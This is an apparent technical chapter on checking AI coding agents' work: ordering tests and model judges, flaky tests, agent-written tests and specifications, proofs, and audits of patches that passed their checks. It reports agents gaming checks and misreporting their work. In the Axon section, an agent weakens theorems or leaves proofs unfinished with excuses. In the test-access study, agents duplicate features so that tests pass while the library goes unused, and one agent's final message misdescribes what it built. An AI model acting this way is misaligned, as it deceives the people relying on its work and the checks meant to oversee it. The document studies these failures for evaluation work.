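A team that uses both programs and a model judge has to decide which to run first and what happens when they disagree. The common advice to put deterministic checks first can mean three different things:

- The harness runs the cheapest checks first.
- A judge can't overrule a failed deterministic check.
- The harness asks a judge only about matters that no program can decide.

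A team can follow one of these rules without the others. For example, a harness could run a quick judge before a slow test suite and still reject any work that fails the tests.

### What the order changes

If a harness accepts work only when it passes every check, and each check gives the same result regardless of order, then the order can't change what the harness accepts. But if the harness stops at the first rejection, the order does change how much time and compute the checks take and which error message the agent sees.

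Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews the mathematics of this choice. If the checks reject work independently of one another, the cheapest order is to divide each check's cost by its probability of rejecting the work and start with the smallest result. Comparing two neighbouring checks, A and B, shows why. With costs c and rejection probabilities f, the average costs are:

```
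A, then B:   c_A + (1 − f_A) × c_B
B, then A:   c_B + (1 − f_B) × c_A
```

Running A first is cheaper when c_A/f_A is smaller than c_B/f_B. Swapping adjacent checks until no swap lowers the cost gives the full order. The next table applies this rule to three checks with invented costs.

| Check | Cost | Work rejected | Cost ÷ rejection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 1 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Tests | 10 | 40% | 25 |
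| Judge | 20 | 25% | 80 |

Suppose the compiler costs 1 unit per attempt, the tests cost 10 and the judge costs 20. If the checks run in that order, every attempt goes through the compiler, 70% reach the tests and 42% reach the judge, so the average cost per attempt is 1 + 7 + 8.4 = 16.4 units. In the reverse order, every attempt goes to the judge, 75% reach the tests and 45% reach the compiler, so the average is 20 + 7.5 + 0.45 = 27.95 units. In either order, 31.5% of attempts pass all three checks.

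The cheapest order sometimes puts the judge before a program. If the tests cost 100 instead of 10, their ratio of cost to rejection rate rises to 250, and the judge should run before them. That order costs 67.5 on average, compared with 79.4 when the tests run before the judge. With these rejection rates, the judge should run before the tests whenever the tests cost more than 32. They could easily cost that much when the judge reads a short diff and the test suite occupies several machines for an hour.

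Checks are rarely independent, since a change with type errors is also likely to fail the tests. The rule still holds for two checks, because the calculation for each order uses only the first check's rejection rate. With three or more, each check's rejection rate depends on which checks the work has already passed. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is then NP-complete, so no fast method is known for large numbers of checks, though one algorithm keeps the average cost within four times the minimum. Five checks have only 120 possible orders, so a team can run all five on a sample of attempts and calculate the cost of each order.

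Estimating the rejection rates is harder than applying the rule. The same ordering problem arises in databases that let users filter documents by asking a language model questions, such as whether a document is a research paper. *Larch* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict each filter's verdict on each document, instead of using one average rate per filter. Its best version used 6% to 30% fewer tokens than existing methods, and the paper found that estimating the rejection rates was the main difficulty. A coding harness might likewise send a change that touches many files to the judge early, because such a change is more likely to go beyond the request.

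The rule also doesn't account for whether a rejection is correct. A judge that costs 20 and rejects half of all work at random has a ratio of 40, so it would run before the more useful judge in the table. A team should therefore measure false rejections before deciding the order, and remove any check whose rejections are mostly false.

### What the agent sees

In a repair loop, the order of the checks also affects the next attempt. A judge that reviews code that doesn't yet compile may comment on lines the agent is about to rewrite. But if the agent has misunderstood the request, an early objection from the judge can save several rounds of trying to make the wrong change pass its tests.

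A harness can avoid this choice by running both the tests and the judge on everything that compiles and returning both results. In the original example, this raises the average cost of checking from 16.4 to 22. If the agent's own work on each attempt costs 50, the fuller feedback offsets this increase once it reduces the number of attempts by about 8%. Running the two checks at the same time also shortens the wait.

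Running checks together can also save money when they share a setup cost, such as building the project on a clean machine. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) studies this kind of batch testing, where the goal is still to find one failure at the lowest cost.

### A small test of programs and judges

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tried to measure how much programs and judges each contribute. Their agent answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. One question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, on England's behalf, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. Programs checked the agent's answers for faults such as a missing answer or the wrong type, and a judge saw only work that had passed these checks.

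The pilot study consisted of 47 runs on five questions with an 8-billion-parameter model. Without checks, the agent never answered a question. With the programs, it answered in eight of ten runs, but the second set of runs repeated the first exactly, so the result is effectively four of five questions. Across the study, a rejection led to a different answer that then passed in nine cases. Programs made eight of those rejections and the judge made one.

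The programs made 24 rejections and the judge made 3, and in both cases a third of the rejections led to a correction. Because the programs ran first, they got the credit for any fault that both would have caught, so these counts don't show that programs are eight times as useful as judges.

The improvement over the unchecked agent is also hard to interpret. The versions with checks had extra loop controls, one of which blocked repeated tool calls. Unchecked agents often failed by repeating one call until they ran out of steps or tokens, so this control alone might have prevented many of the failures. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the checks.

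A second judge reviewed the agent's plans before the agent carried them out, and rejected all five because they did not guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do. The harness then fell back to answering without a plan, and the agent got four of the five questions right. With plans that only programs had checked, it had answered one of ten correctly. Rejecting every plan therefore helped, but only because planning happened to make this agent worse.

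In a few informal runs, the agent more often finished with a fluent answer that the evidence did not support when it used a larger model. The programs passed these answers, and the judge rejected some. As models improve, they may make fewer of the simple mistakes that programs catch easily, so judges and better tests would have to catch a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Turning a judge's objections into programs

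As a team writes more checks, programs can decide more of the questions that once needed a judge. In the pilot, the judge's only successful objection was to a placeholder answer, `finish[...]`, that had passed all seven answer checks. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line program that could catch this. They recommend using a judge during development, turning each recurring objection into a program, and keeping the judge in the finished harness only for questions of meaning.

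OpenAI does something similar in a product for which Codex writes all the code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, explains that the team records review comments and user-reported bugs in the documentation or builds them into its tools. If agents still don't follow a documented rule, the team turns the rule into code. For instance, its custom linters enforce naming conventions and file size limits, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem.

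However, some questions can't be turned into code without losing their meaning. A program can check whether an answer appears in the retrieved text, but a wrong answer can appear there too. A judge still has to decide whether the text supports the answer.

### When a model scorer goes first

When a harness picks the best of several attempts, the order of the checks can change which attempt it picks. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent make 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. They chose among the attempts using tests and a trained scorer that, like SWE-RM, rates the full record of an attempt. The tests included the project's existing ones and new ones written by a second agent.

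| How the harness chose a fix | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Scorer and tests, without a first filter | 49.8% |
| Scorer and tests, with the scorer as first filter | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

With either method alone, results soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked right and wrong fixes. Many passed even on the original faulty code, and others failed the correct fix because the tests themselves contained bugs. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed a wrong fix and failed a right one.

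The scorer could separate fixes that passed the same number of tests, but it relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a scorer on the final code changes alone, the share of issues solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The agent's comments are therefore useful, but they can also mislead. In one failed attempt that the scorer rated as correct, the passages it weighted most included the agent's statement "Great! The fix works."

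The combined method works in three steps:

1. The scorer rates every attempt, and the harness keeps only the highest-rated ones.
2. The harness runs the project's existing tests and keeps the attempts that do best on them.
3. It adds the number of new tests that each remaining attempt passes to the scorer's rating, and picks the highest total.

The scorer can remove an attempt at the start. In the last step, its rating can only break ties, because it lies between 0 and 1 and so can't outweigh an extra passed test.

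Suppose a wrong fix passes nine new tests and is rated 0.2, while a right fix passes only eight, because one test is faulty, and is rated 0.8. If the scorer first filters out low-rated fixes, the wrong fix may be removed before the test results are counted. Without that filter, the wrong fix wins. But in the experiment, the filter added only 1.2 percentage points, or about six issues out of 500. Most of the gain came from combining the two scores.

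### Making the first filter cheaper

Having a scorer read every attempt can use a lot of tokens. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar method with 16 attempts per issue. For the agent DeepSWE-Preview, producing the attempts took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and checking them took over a million.

LatentSift replaces the first reading with a filter that uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model already computed while writing each attempt. The filter compares them with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful attempts at other tasks. It combines this comparison with a score from a small trained model and keeps the better half of the attempts. The tests then run on that half, and the original scorer reads only the attempts left after the tests.

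This cut the tokens used for checking DeepSWE-Preview's attempts by 62%, while the share of issues solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%. For the two other agents in the main comparison, it cut checking tokens by about half, and the share solved rose by 1.2 points for one and did not change for the other.

Much of the saving may be possible without hidden states. Han and colleagues tried keeping the half of the attempts with the fewest steps, which needs no extra model calls either. With that rule, DeepSWE-Preview solved 58.4% of issues, and R2E-Gym's agent solved 47.6%, compared with 47.7% with LatentSift. Even a random half of the attempts contained a correct fix for 93% of the issues that had one, compared with 98% for LatentSift. A team could try the fewest-steps rule first, especially if it uses a commercial model whose hidden states it can't read.

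### Letting a judge overrule a failed check

A harness can require both the tests and a judge to approve work, or it can let the judge accept work that the tests rejected. Suppose the tests pass 90% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work, while the judge accepts 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of incorrect ones, the rates cited in *Checking the Checkers*. If their errors are independent and the agent is right 70% of the time, the results are as follows.

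| Rule | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Accuracy of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 90% | 20% | 91% |
| Both must approve | 75% | 7% | 96% |
| Judge can overrule failed tests | 98% | 47% | 83% |

If the judge can overrule the tests, the harness accepts almost all the correct work, but the amount of wrong work it accepts more than doubles. Only 42% of the work that the tests reject and the judge accepts is correct. In this example, ignoring the judge would be better than letting it overrule the tests.

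The answer changes if the tests are bad enough. If they reject 30% of correct work instead of 10%, about 69% of the work that they reject and the judge accepts is correct. But a team with such tests would usually gain more by fixing them, since an agent that receives their error messages may break correct code.

A judge can help even without the power to accept the work. It can read a failed test and flag it as possibly outdated or unrelated to the change. The harness can then rerun the test or refer it to an engineer while the work stays blocked.

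### Flaky tests

The strongest objection to treating a program's check as final is that programs also reject correct work. For example, a flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code has not changed, sometimes because two parts of the code finish in a different order.

Rare failures add up in a large suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 10,000 runs, about 10% of runs on correct code will include a failure. Such tests are also hard to find. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 10,000 reruns of each project's suite did not reveal every flaky test.

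Flaky failures matter more as agents improve. Suppose they affect 2% of runs on correct code. If an agent's change is wrong 40% of the time and the tests catch every fault, about 3% of failures are false. If the agent is wrong only 2% of the time, about half are false, and feeding those errors back prompts the agent to repair code that isn't broken.

Teams usually rerun a failed test and accept the work if it then passes. Engineers at the software company SAP reported spending 500 hours of computing a day on such reruns for one database product. Reruns also make the check less strict. With up to three runs, a flaky test that fails 5% of the time would block correct work only about once in 8,000 attempts. But if the agent introduces a real timing bug that makes a test fail half the time, three runs reduce the chance of catching it from 50% to 12.5%. A harness should therefore record every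 failure, even when a rerun passes, and look for tests that began failing intermittently after a particular change.

Predicting flaky tests from their code doesn't yet work well enough to replace reruns. Gültekin and colleagues rebuilt two published detectors and tested them on projects outside their training data, using a dataset without the shortcuts in earlier benchmarks. The detectors did no better than always predicting the more common answer. In a separate set of 86 flaky end-to-end tests, the code and logs were enough to identify a cause for only 42%. The rest required more information about the test run, so a judge that reads only the test and its log will often be unable to tell whether a failure is flaky.

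Models can repair some flaky tests. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tool repaired 47.6% of the reproducible flaky tests from industrial code and that developers accepted 51.8% of the repairs. Roughly a quarter of the tests therefore received an accepted repair.

### Failures that repeat but mean something else

A failure can also be repeatable but unrelated to the agent's work, for instance because someone else's change has already broken the build. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes these failures from flaky ones. Rerunning the test doesn't identify them, but running it on the code from before the agent's change often does. If the test fails there too, the harness shouldn't send the failure to the agent to fix as part of the current task.

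A check can also fail because of the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 under different resource limits. When the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory or processor allowance, 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error, compared with 0.5% without a limit. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed anyway, but some needed only a brief increase in memory. A harness should treat such a crash as a missing result and rerun the check, because the agent can't learn anything about its code from the crash.

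Other tests reject correct work every time because they check for something that was not in the request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and 59.4% of the issues had serious faults in the tests or the description.

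In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required details of one specific solution. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue description did not mention, so a correct fix that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour outside the issue description. One description covered a single fix to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three problems.

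OpenAI chose issues that were difficult for its model, so these percentages don't apply to tests in general. Still, the faulty cases make up about 16% of all the issues, even though three experts had screened every issue before the benchmark was released.

The benchmark also hides its tests from the agent. In a working harness with a repair loop, the agent would see that `get_annotation` was missing and could add it, so the false rejection would lead only to a little unnecessary work. But if a test requires the wrong behaviour, as the web shop's outdated €60 test does, feedback makes matters worse.

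A failed deterministic check should block an agent's work, but a person (not the agent) should be able to correct or remove the check.

Some teams let fewer checks block a merge so that work keeps moving. Lopopolo writes that OpenAI's agent-written product has few blocking checks, and that the team often handles flaky failures with a later run instead of holding up the change. He argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so waiting slows the team more than correcting mistakes does. He adds that this policy would be irresponsible in a project with fewer changes. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at the company, and he gives no figures for how many faulty changes got through. The policy would be much riskier for software that handles payments, where a later correction might not undo the harm.

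## Second agents that write tests and other executable checks

When a project has no test for a new requirement, a harness can have a second agent write one instead of reviewing the work. The harness can then run that test on every attempt, using no more compute than an ordinary test. Engineers can also read the test before they rely on it. But any mistake the agent makes in the test is repeated on every run, as with the faulty tests that R2E-Gym's second agent wrote.

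### Separating the test from the repair

An agent that forgets empty lists when it writes a fix will probably forget them in its own test too. To avoid this, the harness in *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has one agent write the fix and another write the test.

The test agent writes a test from the issue and the original code, without ever seeing an attempted fix. The harness keeps the test only if it fails on the original code, which still contains the bug. The repair agent then writes a fix and has up to five more rounds to improve it using the test's output, but it can't change the test. The loop stops when the fix passes, although the repair agent can submit a failing fix if it thinks the test is wrong.

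One issue in Django, a Python web framework, called for an error when an argument had the wrong type. The repair agent's first fix skipped the type check if the argument was empty, so an empty list got through. The test agent had written a test with an empty list, and the repair agent used the test's output to correct the condition.

Tao and colleagues trained two copies of an open model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. One, the test agent, first learned to imitate 5,000 recorded runs of a stronger model. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A test scored zero unless it failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. A test that did both scored 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how well it distinguished correct from incorrect fixes among up to eight other attempts.

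The repair agent trained with feedback from one official test per issue. It scored 1.5 for solving the issue on the first attempt and 1.0 for solving it after feedback. The higher score for a first-attempt solution discouraged it from submitting a careless fix and waiting for the test result. A fix that passed the one test but failed the rest of the official suite scored 0.2.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each repair agent solved. A test is valid if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix.

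| Source of the feedback | Issues with a valid test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The trained repair agent solved 68.3% of issues before feedback and 72.6% after feedback from the trained test agent. Tests from the untrained test agent lowered both repair agents' scores by almost four points. The harness's entry check couldn't prevent this, because a test for the wrong behaviour also fails on the faulty code. Tao and colleagues did not compare feedback with an equal number of fresh attempts, but extra rounds alone can't explain the gain, because the untrained agent's tests also led to extra rounds and scores fell.

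Official tests raised the score to 77.6%, 5.0 points higher than the trained test agent's tests did. Invalid tests seem to explain little of this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid tests for far more issues than the trained agent did, yet its tests added only 0.9 points. A valid test can still be incomplete, and each generated set of tests covered only one behaviour from the issue.

Results were similar on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. When GPT-5.6 Sol repaired code using tests it had written in a separate run, its score rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while using the official tests raised it to 73.4%. A fix in Pro must make an average of 14 failing official tests pass, compared with 3 in SWE-bench Verified, so a test of one behaviour leaves more of the required behaviour unchecked.

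The official tests also had an unfair advantage, because they were part of the suite that scored the work. Their output could reveal details missing from the issue, such as a required function name. Even a perfect test writer working only from the issue might therefore not produce tests that helped as much as the official ones.

The test agent was trained only on Python projects. It wrote valid tests for 66.7% of issues in Rust and 58.3% in C++, but only 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java. A team would need to measure this rate on its own code before using such tests to guide repairs.

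### Checks that reject everything

ExecCritic's harness confirms that a test can fail, but not that correct work would pass it. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rejecting correct work is the most common error in the checks agents write. They gave agents the instructions and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked for a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects the rest. The tasks involved calling tools, changing records in a simulated shop or bank, or fixing code. They tested the programs on cases hidden from the agents, with 1,566 valid solutions, including unusual ones, and 3,427 invalid ones, including deliberate attempts to fool the check.

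The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra did best when all 19 models used the same harness, scoring 62.1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in that harness but 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest score in any harness.

Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones. At these average rates, acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 12, compared with 2.5 for approval by the model judge, though the tasks were different.

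The averages don't show that false rejections are concentrated in a minority of programs. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's programs, about a third rejected every solution to their task, and these produced more than 93% of the false rejections. The other programs rarely rejected valid work. A harness should therefore treat a newly written check as possibly faulty if it has rejected several different attempts and accepted none.

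The programs that Yin and colleagues examined usually enforced a rule the task did not contain. In one banking task, the program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the program rejected them all. Another had to recognise three office items in an order by keyword, but its keyword list lacked "Headphones".

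The agents had tested their programs, but not in a way that could expose these rules. Of 16 faulty programs, eight passed tests that used only solutions the mistaken rule allowed. The agent submitted the other eight without ever seeing a correct solution pass. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each problem is. They recommend tracing every rule back to the task and testing solutions that differ in permitted ways, but they did not measure whether this helps.

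Yin and colleagues also removed 45 of their original 267 tasks because the source benchmarks' checks or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Searching for checks with labelled examples

Examples of right and wrong work would quickly expose a check that rejects everything. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses such examples to search for a small set of Python functions that together predict whether a model's output is right. The search works as follows:

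1. A model writes up to three initial sets of functions.
2. The harness runs each set on the labelled outputs and gives it a score.
3. For the highest-scoring set, a model receives examples of false acceptances and false rejections and diagnoses their causes.
4. Another call to the model writes up to three revised sets, which join the pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat 20 times, and the search returns the set with the best predictions.

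The score in step 2 has four parts:

```
score = F1 + α × novelty − β × number of functions + γ × balance
```

F1 combines the share of accepted outputs that are right with the share of right outputs that the set accepts. Novelty is higher for sets that the search has seldom tried to improve, which keeps the search from refining one idea indefinitely. Balance is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the right outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. A set that rejects everything therefore gets no balance bonus.

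The final sets had between one and six functions. The largest improvement was on a benchmark of complex function calls, where F1 rose from 30.1 for GPT-5.4's best initial set to 85.1 after the search. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on programming problems, the search brought no improvement. These scores come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the functions would do on new work.

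Outputs from another model were a harder test, and the results varied. The set that had scored 85.1 on outputs from GPT-4.1 scored only 49.7 on those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no better than before the search. A set that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for an instruction-following benchmark scored 79.5 on the new outputs, close to its 81.5 on the original ones.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 call the functions on its draft answers and then revise them. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on instruction following (from 34.7% to 51.7%), where the functions give feedback that is easy to act on, but by only 1.6 to 6.6 points on the three other benchmarks. They did not compare this with letting GPT-4.1 revise without the functions, so part of the gain may come from revising alone.

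The functions are deterministic, but a model first extracts the fields they need, such as the final answer or the list of steps. If the model extracts the wrong answer, a correct function will return the wrong verdict.

### Proofs that an agent can repair

Formal proof is the extreme case of an executable check. A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes the stated theorem, so nobody has to trust or read the proof. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code wrote in 34 days under Rinard's supervision, together with machine-checked proofs, written in the language Lean, that the compiled program behaves like the original. Rinard did not examine the verified code.

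Axon checks its optimisations differently. Each one rewrites a program to run faster and produces a certificate, a proof that this rewrite preserved the program's behaviour. A checker tests 31 conditions and discards the rewrite if any fails, so a faulty optimisation can lose a speedup but can't make the compiled program wrong. Claude Code also proved that every rewrite the checker accepts is correct.

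In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), Rinard ran nearly 14,000 random programs through these optimisations and had agents deal with the rejected certificates. Fourteen repairs eliminated all the rejections and cost about $149 at list prices. One repair fixed a real error in which an optimisation stored two values in the same place, overwriting one that the program still needed.

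Eight of the 14 repairs changed the checker, which had been rejecting valid certificates. For example, its check for division by zero also restricted the number being divided, although only the divisor matters. Whenever the agent edited the checker, it also had to repair the proof that the rewrites the checker accepts are correct, so it could loosen the checker only in ways that kept it reliable.

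That protection depends on the agent not changing the theorem. While building Axon, Claude Code sometimes weakened a theorem's conclusion, added assumptions or left part of the proof unfinished with an excuse when the proof was difficult. Lean marks unfinished proofs, but it will accept a complete proof of a weaker theorem. A harness therefore needs to protect theorem statements from the agent as carefully as it protects test files.

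The theorem also describes only a model of the processor. Rinard compared the model with the processor by running 8,200 random sequences of machine instructions, and 82% exposed a defect in the model or in the unverified code that prints the instructions as text. In one case, the model put negative decimal numbers in the wrong order. Five repairs fixed these defects, and another 4,600 sequences exposed no more. Because the sequences were random, the 82% doesn't show how often a real compiled program would have failed.

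An earlier bug made the compiler store values in a part of the processor that macOS reserves. An ordinary test caught this, but a proof could easily have missed it because its model covered the hardware but not the operating system.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can also succeed because the formal statement requires less than the person wanted. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. They also collected 182 small programs whose specifications did not match the written requirements, and the verifier passed every one.

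How often models write such statements depends on the task and the model. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had agents translate 581 programming problems into formal specifications. The harness ran these specifications on hidden examples of valid and invalid inputs and outputs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and other leading models got 51.1% to 57.8%. A typical error would be to accept any position of a number in a list when the problem asks for the first.

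In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent using GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. One statement concerned sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each member. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse as zero for any matrix that has no inverse, so the agent's version also covered a set containing only the zero matrix, for which the theorem is false.

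Lean's error messages raised the share of the agent's statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional statements as unfaithful. An agent can get a statement to compile by changing what the theorem means.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for about 95% of the statements in a single attempt, and a GPT-5.2 judge rejected 54 of their translations. A closer review by two newer models found only four real translation errors among the 54, so most of the apparent errors were now the judge's mistakes. However, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

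Writing a faithful specification is harder when the model can see faulty code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the bug for only about a quarter of the 903 incorrect programs. The true share may be higher for GPT-5.5, because its specifications for a third of the programs were too complex to classify.

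Between 4% and 9% of the wrong programs passed verification. Most of them passed because the specification described what the faulty code did. Repair rounds did not reliably help. GPT-5.5's specifications for wrong programs were best after one repair and then got worse, perhaps because the model kept adjusting them to fit the code.

Most correct programs failed verification too. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 25.2% of correct programs passed, compared with 3.7% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 7. With GPT-5.4 mini's specifications, a pass multiplied the odds by only 1.6. The proof checker made no mistakes in either case, but how informative its results were depended on the specifications.

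A team can test a specification by running it on examples. Agarwal and colleagues did this and found that a model judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that execution caught. Where examples are scarce, Amster and colleagues have one model translate the specification back into plain English, and a second model compares the translation with the original requirement. The first model isn't shown the requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to find sorting in the specification.

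On specifications and theorems in four formal languages, a direct judge's average accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements was between 79.6% and 84.0%. This method raised it to between 87.9% and 93.1%. About half of the gain remained when the direct judge received the same guidance on which differences to ignore. The strongest judge gained little in a similar test, because it was already right more than 91% of the time.

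The English version also lets a person check the specification without knowing the formal language. If the web shop's specification wrongly set the threshold at €500, the developer would read that orders of €500 or more ship free and could spot the mistake.

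## Audits of work that passed its checks

A harness can't count its false acceptances, because wrong work that passed its checks looks the same in the logs as correct work. Researchers find these errors by rechecking accepted work in other ways, such as running new tests, comparing it with the developers' own fix or reading the code.

### A library that the tests never ran

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to port a table component from one web framework, React, to another, Angular. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers asked for a library of reusable parts that developers could build into their own applications, and ruled out "monolithic demos". The React code served as the specification, so the agents could look up any behaviour they were unsure about.

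The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for instance by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. Because a browser can show the table only inside an application, the tests ran against a small demonstration app that was supposed to use the library. The original React table passes all 222 tests.

Each agent made nine attempts. In three, it had no access to the tests. In three others, it could run them at any time but saw only their names and results, and the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last three, it had the same access without that warning. The table shows the scores and the number of attempts in which part of the library was unused or missing.

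| Access to the tests | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs affected | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. All 11 runs that used the tests scored 221 or 222.

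To find the affected runs, Ma and colleagues audited four features that must track the table's state: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they traced whether the demonstration app called the library. At least one feature failed this audit in seven of the 12 runs with access. In 12 cases across those runs, the library had its own version of the feature, but the app never called it because the agent had written a second version inside the app. In another eight cases, only the app had a working version. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's final message listed "standalone table primitives" among the things it had built.

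The researchers confirmed the audit by emptying the library's version of each unused feature and rerunning the tests. The results did not change for any of the 12 features. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed without the library's resizing code. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run whose app did use its library. A developer who installed the GPT-5.5 library would therefore get resizing code that none of the 222 tests had exercised.

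GPT-5.5 left library features unused or missing in all five runs in which it used the tests, even with the warning. Claude did so in two of six, both without the warning. With so few runs, chance could explain some of the difference between the agents and all of the warning's apparent benefit. The prompts with and without the warning also differed in other ways, which could have contributed to that benefit. Copilot also gives each model its own instructions and tools, so the difference between the agents may not come from the models alone.

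Claude's four sound libraries were also worse when it had the tests, though the effect was milder. In those runs it wrote no unit test files and never prepared a library for publication, whereas without the tests it wrote 10 or 11 unit test files per run and prepared every library for publication.

Libraries that agents built without the tests lacked between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours, so withholding the tests did not solve the problem. Those agents had checked their work with unit tests, which involved no clicking or dragging in a browser.

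### How often accepted patches are wrong

SWE-bench checks a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's check. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed.

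They then showed a model each patch next to the developers' fix and asked it to write a test that one would pass and the other would fail. This produced a working test for 260 patches (29.6%). A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be right, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51. Together with the failures from the full test suites, this suggests that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

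Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else. For example, one setting in SymPy, a mathematics library, made it reject valid points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was in use. SymPy then accepted invalid points as well as valid ones, and none of the tests included an invalid point.

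The 11% is the share of accepted work that is wrong, which depends on the agent as well as the tests (see the formula for accepted work). The tests' false acceptance rate, the share of wrong attempts they passed, was at least 13%, since they passed about 96 wrong patches and at most 623 other attempts were wrong.

Newer audits give higher figures. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for code that the existing suites didn't reach, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of these rejections may be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that, before their main evaluation, Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 issues because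 the tests required details of the developers' fix.

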